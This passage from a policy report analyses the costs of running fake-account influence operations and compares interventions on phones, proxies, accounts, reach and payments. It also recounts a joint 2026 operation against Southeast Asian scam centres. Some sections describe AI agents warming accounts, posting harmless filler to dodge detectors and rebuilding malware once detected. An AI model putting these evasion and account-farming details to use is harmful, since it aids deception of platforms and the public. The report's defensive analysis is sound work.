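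The remedies that Arroyo and colleagues propose fit this diagnosis poorly. Three of their eight strategies concern proving that a picture or article is authentic, such as with digital signatures. But the *Gazette* could sign every article it published, and the signature would correctly confirm that the article came from the *Gazette*. They also call for better identification of suppliers and intermediaries, which is closer to the problem, but they do not estimate how much losing a supplier would hurt an operator.

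### Fewer people to leak, hire or arrest

Outsiders know so much about the Social Design Agency partly because it is large. A firm with hundreds of staff needs meeting notes, assignments and reports to the client, and thieves can copy all of these. AI agents could largely take over several of the jobs described in the EU's sanctions list, such as monitoring the news and drawing caricatures. A successor with five employees would have fewer people to sanction and fewer who might talk to a journalist. A sponsor might not need a contractor at all, in which case there would be no invoices either.

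Small teams have weaknesses of their own. Arresting one of two operators disrupts a campaign far more than arresting one of 200. Agents also need written instructions and may keep memory files, so a single stolen computer could reveal the whole campaign. If the operator uses a closed model, the model's developer may hold much of the same information.

Checking customers' identities will also get harder. INSS cites Microsoft's finding that the use of AI-generated identity documents rose by 195 percent in a year, and it expects operators to keep using front companies to rent servers and pay bills. British company records once listed more than 11,000 Chinese firms at one man's flat in Cardiff. That did not require AI, and a limit on how many companies can share a home address without review would have caught it.

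## Comparing the stages by the cost an intervention adds

Payments, proxies and phone numbers differ in how easily an operator can replace them. The table applies the five questions for a possible chokepoint to each stage and lists who could intervene. The evidence column shows whether anyone measured conditions before and after an intervention, or whether only case reports or arguments exist.

| Stage | Necessary? | Few suppliers? | Slow or costly to replace? | Cost to honest users | Can an agent find a substitute? | Who can act | Evidence |
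|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | Yes, for fluent text in bulk | Few make the best models, but anyone can copy an open-weight one | No | Low | Yes | AI companies | Case reports of bans and returns |
| Domains | Only for websites | No | No, a day at most | High when a real site goes down by mistake | Yes | Registrars, registries, courts | Before and after: Doppelganger kept publishing at about the same rate |
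| Hosting | Only for websites | Many hosts, fewer carriers willing to connect notorious ones | Rarely | Moderate, since other customers can lose data | Yes | Hosts, carriers, courts | Before and after, for scanning traffic but not propaganda |
| Phone numbers | On most platforms | Partly | Not at current prices | High for identity rules, low for limits on reuse | Yes, from another vendor | Platforms, carriers, regulators | Before and after, for account prices in 2014 |
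| Residential proxies | Often useful | 10 to 15 companies with their own networks | For sellers, sometimes months; for buyers, no | Moderate | Yes | App stores, device sellers, courts | Before and after, for the proxy pools but not influence accounts |
| Accounts | For most operations | Each platform controls its own | Yes, if they have a history or followers | Depends on the check | For new accounts, but not old ones | Platforms | Before and after: Twitter's 2013 suspensions |
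| Amplification | Yes | Each platform controls its own ranking; editors are many | Yes, where it depends on trust | Low to moderate | Partly | Platforms, editors | Case reports and argument |
| Contractors and payments | Payment usually; a contractor, no | Few banks in the spam trade, many contractors | For card sellers, yes; for states, no | Low to moderate | For staff, but not a bank account | Banks, prosecutors, sanctions authorities | Before and after, for pirated software; case reports for influence firms |

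No stage meets every criterion. Accounts with a history and access to an audience come closest, because operators can't replace them quickly with money alone. But nobody has published a before-and-after measurement of a change to amplification, so it may look strong partly because nobody has tested how operators would adapt. Domains look weak partly because researchers could easily count the replacements.

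The table also can't show how much an intervention would cost an operator. That requires a budget.

### A monthly budget for 1,000 accounts

An operator that wants to keep a fixed number of accounts working must replace those it loses, connect the rest and pay for its websites. Its monthly cost is roughly:

M = N × r × (s + a + w) + N × p + F

The values below describe an invented operation. Only the phone prices, the proxy price and the wage range come from published figures.

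| Symbol | Meaning | Value used | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| N | Live accounts | 1,000 | Assumed |
| r | Share of accounts lost each month | 0.5 | Assumed |
| s | Phone check, per new account | $0.08 or $5 | Russia's average code price, and slightly more than Japan's |
| a | Other sign-up inputs, per new account | $1.40 | Assumed: 5 cents for an email address and a CAPTCHA, and $1.35 for a month of proxy traffic during warming |
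| w | Warming labour, per new account | $5 | Assumed: two minutes a day for 30 days, at $5 an hour |
| p | Proxy cost per live account | $1.35 | Assumed use of 0.6 gigabytes a month, at a surveyed price of $2.25 per gigabyte |
| F | Domains and hosting | $100 | Assumed |

With these values, the operator replaces 500 accounts a month. Phone checks cost $40 a month at 8 cents each and $2,500 at $5 each. If the platform removes every account each month, the figures become $80 and $5,000.

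The loss rate is the hardest value to estimate. In a 2024 experiment, the NATO StratCom COE, a Riga centre that buys fake engagement to test platforms, found that X removed 50 percent of the fake accounts it had identified, while most platforms struggled. This is a share of one sample rather than a monthly rate, so it only loosely supports r = 0.5. Platforms know how long the fake accounts they remove have lasted and could publish the distribution.

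The advertised price of a code can also understate s if the vendor charges for failures. At the American average of 26 cents per code, each successful account then costs $1.24 when 21 percent of codes work and 29 cents when 90 percent do. A platform that gets better at rejecting virtual numbers therefore raises the operator's cost without any help from carriers or governments.

### Price and loss rate multiply

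Suppose agents warm the accounts, so w is zero, and a language model writes the posts for $300 a month, a figure explained below. The whole monthly budget is then:

| | Phone check at $0.08 | Phone check at $5 |
|---|---|---|
| Half the accounts lost each month | $2,490 | $4,950 |
| All the accounts lost each month | $3,230 | $8,150 |

Raising the phone price alone adds $2,460, and raising the loss rate alone adds $740. Together they add $5,660, which is $2,460 more than the sum of the separate effects, because the operator pays the higher phone price on twice as many replacements.

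Platforms determine how quickly they remove accounts, while carriers and governments influence the price of numbers. A country that makes SIM cards expensive achieves little if platforms rarely remove accounts, because operators pay for each number once and keep the accounts.

The phone price in the formula is the price of the cheapest number that suits the operator's purpose, so a price rise in Britain alone would hardly change s on Facebook but could change it a lot on WhatsApp.

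### What agents do to the mix of costs

Labour used to make up most of these budgets. Musser (2023), in *A Cost Analysis of Generative Language Models and Influence Operations*, collected press reports on Russian troll farms, in which wages ranged from $1.41 to $9.53 an hour and output from about 5 to 25 posts an hour. Sampling across those ranges gave an average cost of 44 cents a post, compared with about one cent for a model working without human review.

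At one post per account per day, the 1,000 accounts publish 30,000 posts a month. By Musser's averages, producing them costs $13,200 by hand or $300 with a language model.

| Monthly cost | People write and warm | Model writes, people warm | Agents do both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phone checks at $0.08 | $40 | $40 | $40 |
| Other sign-up inputs | $700 | $700 | $700 |
| Proxies for live accounts | $1,350 | $1,350 | $1,350 |
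| Domains and hosting | $100 | $100 | $100 |
| Warming labour | $2,500 | $2,500 | $0 |
| Writing | $13,200 | $300 | $300 |
| **Total** | **$17,890** | **$4,990** | **$2,490** |
| Share spent on the first four items | 12% | 44% | 88% |

The operator spends the same $2,190 on phone checks, other sign-up inputs, proxies, domains and hosting in all three cases. These purchases make up most of the budget when agents run the operation. A phone price of $5 would add 14 percent to the cost of the manual operation but nearly double the cost of the agent-run one. This favours acting on suppliers, because an operator that has automated its labour has few other costs left to cut.

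The change in proportion can mislead because, even with $5 phone checks, the agent-run operation costs $4,950, less than a third of what the manual operation costs with cheap checks. Interventions against suppliers would cancel only part of the saving from automation.

The assumption of nearly free labour could also be wrong. An agent that browses, plans and checks its work processes far more text than it posts. If this raised the model's bill tenfold to $3,000, computing would become the largest item. An operator could avoid most of that cost by running an open-weight model on its own hardware. Musser similarly concluded that monitoring by AI companies adds little to an operator's costs when open models are available.

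### If agents keep accounts alive

The strongest objection to targeting suppliers is that agents may lose fewer accounts and find cheaper suppliers. If monthly account losses fell from 50 to 10 percent, the agent-run operation would replace 100 accounts instead of 500. Its budget would fall to $1,898, and raising the phone price to $5 would add $492 instead of $2,460. If agents also found proxies at the grey-market price of 30 cents per gigabyte, the budget would drop to $611.

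*TeleTwin* (2026), a simulation of crisis discussion on the messaging service Telegram, shows one way agents might achieve this. Its invented campaign channels imitate the style of ordinary channels. Each day, every campaign channel publishes ten harmless posts reacting to real headlines and posts the campaign's message at four set times. Some campaigns spread claims about an invented relief group, while others make only vague claims, such as that a humanitarian corridor will soon open. Vague claims are harder to match because they don't share an unusual name. The Port Ansel contractor's claim that the terminal would spoil the harbour would be similarly vague.

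If 1,000 accounts each publish ten harmless posts a day, they need 300,000 posts a month. At Musser's averages, paying people to write them would cost $132,000, which no small contractor could afford. Using a model would cost $3,000, still more than the $592 the operator would save by losing fewer accounts. But at the writing speed assumed earlier, one consumer graphics card could produce that many 30-word posts in about five days. An operator with its own model could therefore disguise its accounts with harmless posts on a scale that used to be impractical.

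Olejnik and colleagues argue that when each account looks ordinary, detectors have to examine the campaign across accounts and over time. If platforms did this well, an operator might lose almost nothing for months and then lose all 1,000 accounts in a day. Phone prices would then matter mainly on the day of a takedown, when rebuilding with agents would cost $1,480 with 8-cent phone checks and $6,400 with $5 ones. The new accounts would also need a month of warming unless the operator had spares ready.

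AI agents also let attackers respond to interventions faster. In the suspected Russian espionage case, agents rebuilt malware whenever security products detected it. Anthropic argues that this shifts the burden back to defenders, whose detections used to force attackers to spend time on new tools. Rebuilding works less well for inputs that attackers have to buy, such as phone numbers, because an agent can replace them only if someone is selling more.

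Meta reports that scammers have not automated their work from end to end either. They still struggle to set up convincing companies to receive money, and to move and launder it. Influence operations rarely need to do either, so this obstacle rarely slows them. Meta also says that scaling online infrastructure remains difficult because established platforms have long experience in detecting scripts. This difficulty directly affects r, and it could ease as agents behave less like scripts.

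If agents help operators lose fewer accounts, the case for raising phone-number prices weakens more than the case for removing accounts. The best response is to increase losses again by finding whole networks, because higher phone-number prices help only in proportion to the platform's success at removing accounts.

### Dividing by the people reached

Operators use accounts to reach people. Dividing the budget by the number of real people who see the material gives a cost per person, which ranks the interventions differently. The table starts from the agent-run budget and an assumed reach of 5,000 real people a month. The size of each change is also assumed.

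| Change | Monthly cost | People reached | Cost per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $2,490 | 5,000 | $0.50 |
| Domains and hosting double in price | $2,590 | 5,000 | $0.52 |
| All accounts lost each month instead of half | $3,230 | 5,000 | $0.65 |
| Proxies double in price | $4,515 | 5,000 | $0.90 |
| Phone checks rise from $0.08 to $5 | $4,950 | 5,000 | $0.99 |
| The ranking system cuts the accounts' reach by 80% | $2,490 | 1,000 | $2.49 |

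Cutting reach ranks first by cost per person, though it would rank last by M because it adds nothing to the operator's monthly bill. Account removal should probably rank higher too, because replacement accounts start without followers. If losing every account each month also halved the audience, the cost per person would be $1.29, higher than under any of the price rises.

The phone row is based on a sixtyfold price rise, far larger than any measured intervention has produced. Doubling the price from 8 to 16 cents would add $40 a month, or less than a cent per person reached.

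Real networks divide their spending differently. The French-Spanish network in Meta's report used 14 accounts and 24 Pages, and spent about $21,400 on advertising. Phone numbers for those accounts would have cost $70 even at $5 a check, so the network's weak point was ad review. Expensive phone checks and fast removal would have hurt the Israeli for-hire network more, because it had 1,259 accounts and spent almost nothing on ads.

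Research on persuasion by chatbots also suggests that reach is the limiting factor. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025) estimated that winning a vote through conversation with a chatbot costs $48 to $74, compared with $100 for human persuasion. But when the researchers advertised on Meta's services, only 73 of the 8,253 users who saw the ad made at least two statements to the chatbot. At that rate, an ad shown to all 20,000 people assumed to live in Port Ansel would start about 177 conversations. The cost estimates also assume that the chatbot is as persuasive in daily life as it was in a survey experiment, which may overstate its effect.

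An operation's cost should be divided by the number of real people it reaches. According to the University of Cambridge, a 2022 study found that about €10 buys some 90,000 fake views or 200 fake comments on a typical post, so dividing by views would make almost any operation look cheap and successful. A contractor might prefer that figure because it can be shown to clients who cannot check it. Platforms that delete fake engagement from public totals would make such contractors' work harder to sell, even if no voter had ever seen the fake engagement.

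Amplification isn't the bottleneck for every campaign. Believable accounts are the scarcest input for a campaign aimed only at Port Ansel's nine councillors, and nothing in the formula matters much for a state that owns a radio station.

### When a higher bill changes behaviour

Suppose a firm that sells influence charges a client $6,000 a month to run the 1,000 accounts. If phone checks cost 8 cents each and half the accounts are lost each month, the firm makes a monthly profit of $3,510. If phone checks rise to $5, the profit falls to $1,050. If the platform also removes every account each month, the firm loses $2,150 a month.

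The firm can then raise its fee, run fewer accounts or drop the job, depending on the client. A shipping company that expects to gain millions from defeating a competitor's terminal would probably pay an extra few thousand dollars, but a candidate for a town council might not. Raising costs therefore works best against small clients and low-value campaigns, because a determined sponsor can pay the difference.

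States can absorb far higher costs. Musser cites a press estimate that the Internet Research Agency, the Russian troll farm, had a budget of $10 million in 2014. The most expensive combination above, $8,150 a month, comes to $97,800 a year, or about 1 percent of that budget. At the same high prices and losses, an operation would need around 100,000 accounts for its bill to match the whole budget.

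INSS observes that online influence is still a small part of what states spend on defence and intelligence, and that criminal suppliers offer services that states would find expensive or difficult to develop themselves. A state could evidently pay more, but if those suppliers became unreliable, it might have to build its own services, which takes time. The formula leaves out delay. A state that lost its accounts ten days before an election and had no reserve could not make up the lost time by spending more.

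### The scam-centre operation of May 2026

If price and loss rate multiply, companies that control different stages should achieve more by acting together. The largest recent attempt at this targeted fraud. Scam centres in Myanmar, Cambodia and Laos use trafficked workers to befriend people online and persuade them to invest in fraudulent schemes. The centres need accounts to reach victims, as well as internet connections, servers, payment channels and buildings, and no single company controls all of these.

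From 18 May 2026, the US Justice Department's Scam Center Strike Force brought companies and foreign police to Washington for four days. Federal investigators shared information on specific targets, and the companies used it alongside their own records to find customers who were breaking their terms of service. According to Meta's *Leading Tech Companies and Law Enforcement Join Forces* (2026) and its August report, each partner acted on the part it controlled:

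- **Accounts:** Meta removed more than 1.4 million accounts, Pages and groups, and Microsoft suspended about 20,000 accounts.
- **Money:** Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange, froze more than $3 million.
- **Connections:** SpaceX cut off thousands of Starlink kits, which provide internet access by satellite.
- **People:** Police arrested 63 suspects and identified possible new scam centres.

The official account differs on some points. The IRS's *Scam Center Strike Force announces results of U.S. & private industry 'Disruption Week'* (2026) reports only seven arrests in Thailand and more than $3.8 million frozen, perhaps because several companies took part in freezing the money. It also reports that participants took down servers and other hosting infrastructure. Meta's June announcement describes the Starlink disconnections as part of continuing work, so some may have happened before that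 week.

It was the third such operation, each larger than the last. CPO Magazine's *Meta and Law Enforcement Take Down 150,000 Scam Accounts* gives the figures for December 2025, and Meta (2026) reported those for March.

| Joint operation | Assets Meta removed | Police action |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | 59,000 | 6 arrest warrants |
| March 2026 | More than 150,000 | 21 arrests |
| May 2026 | More than 1.4 million | 63 arrests |

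These figures measure what the companies and police did, not how quickly the centres replaced their accounts or whether people lost less money afterwards. The rising totals could reflect better detection, a broader operation or a larger supply of fake accounts. The $3.8 million frozen is about 0.05 percent of the $7.2 billion that Americans reported losing to these scams in 2025.

Signs of displacement also appeared before the May operation's effects could be known. Meta says that sustained pressure on the region's scam centres coincided with activity elsewhere, including in Sri Lanka, where authorities arrested more than a thousand foreign nationals. Meta believes that disruption is most effective when partners act at the same time, each on its own layer. The multiplication in the formula supports this in principle, but no one has published a comparison of a joint operation with the same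 measures taken separately.

### Would it work without victims who report losses?

Fraud cases depend heavily on victims, who know that someone has harmed them and can hand over messages, email addresses and payment details. Meta found more than 2,000 accounts using fraud-linked email addresses from the National Elder Fraud Coordination Center. When money has been stolen, companies have a clear reason to freeze a wallet and prosecutors have a clear offence to charge. Politicians can also see from reported losses why the work deserves a budget.

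A resident who believes a false story about the terminal usually doesn't know it is false, and has no bank statement to prove the harm. Some anti-fraud work deals with a similar problem. Meta notes that people who gave to fake animal charities often never realised they had been deceived, and that users tended to see a gift-card scam's bait posts as harmless clutter. It found the 575,000 dormant accounts from Pakistan before they could cheat anyone. In these cases, Meta relied on registration patterns, shared devices and links between accounts.

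A version aimed at influence campaigns could therefore copy much of the operation. Platforms, email providers and hosts can enforce their own terms of service, which forbid fake identities whatever the accounts post. AI companies could also take part, since information from OpenAI led Meta to the Burke Institute's network. Freezing money would be harder to copy, because a client's payment for a campaign is not stolen property. Arrests would require another offence, such as breaking sanctions, hijacking household devices or using somebody's identity.

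Some influence operations have victims who can complain. A newspaper can report a copied website, an activist can report a cloned account, and the owner of a television can object to strangers using its internet connection. Fraud victims can help indirectly when fraudsters and influence operations use the same SIM farm or proxy company. But an operation like the *Port Ansel Gazette*, with original branding, legal hosting and invented people, may harm nobody who would think of calling the police.

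The lack of complaints also removes a safeguard, because a victim's report of a theft helps show that the target of enforcement is a criminal. If a government gives platforms a list of political accounts, the list could include genuine critics. Companies in a joint operation should therefore check each account against their own evidence of deception, publish their criteria and let owners appeal. The government could limit its part to evidence about suppliers and foreign operators, and leave judgments about individual posters to the platforms.

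To know whether the operation had worked, the organisers would need a substitute for reported losses. They could track the survival of new fake accounts, the price of verification codes and the reach of known networks for several months before and after the operation. Ideally, some platforms would join a few months later than others, so that researchers could separate the operation's effect from market-wide changes.
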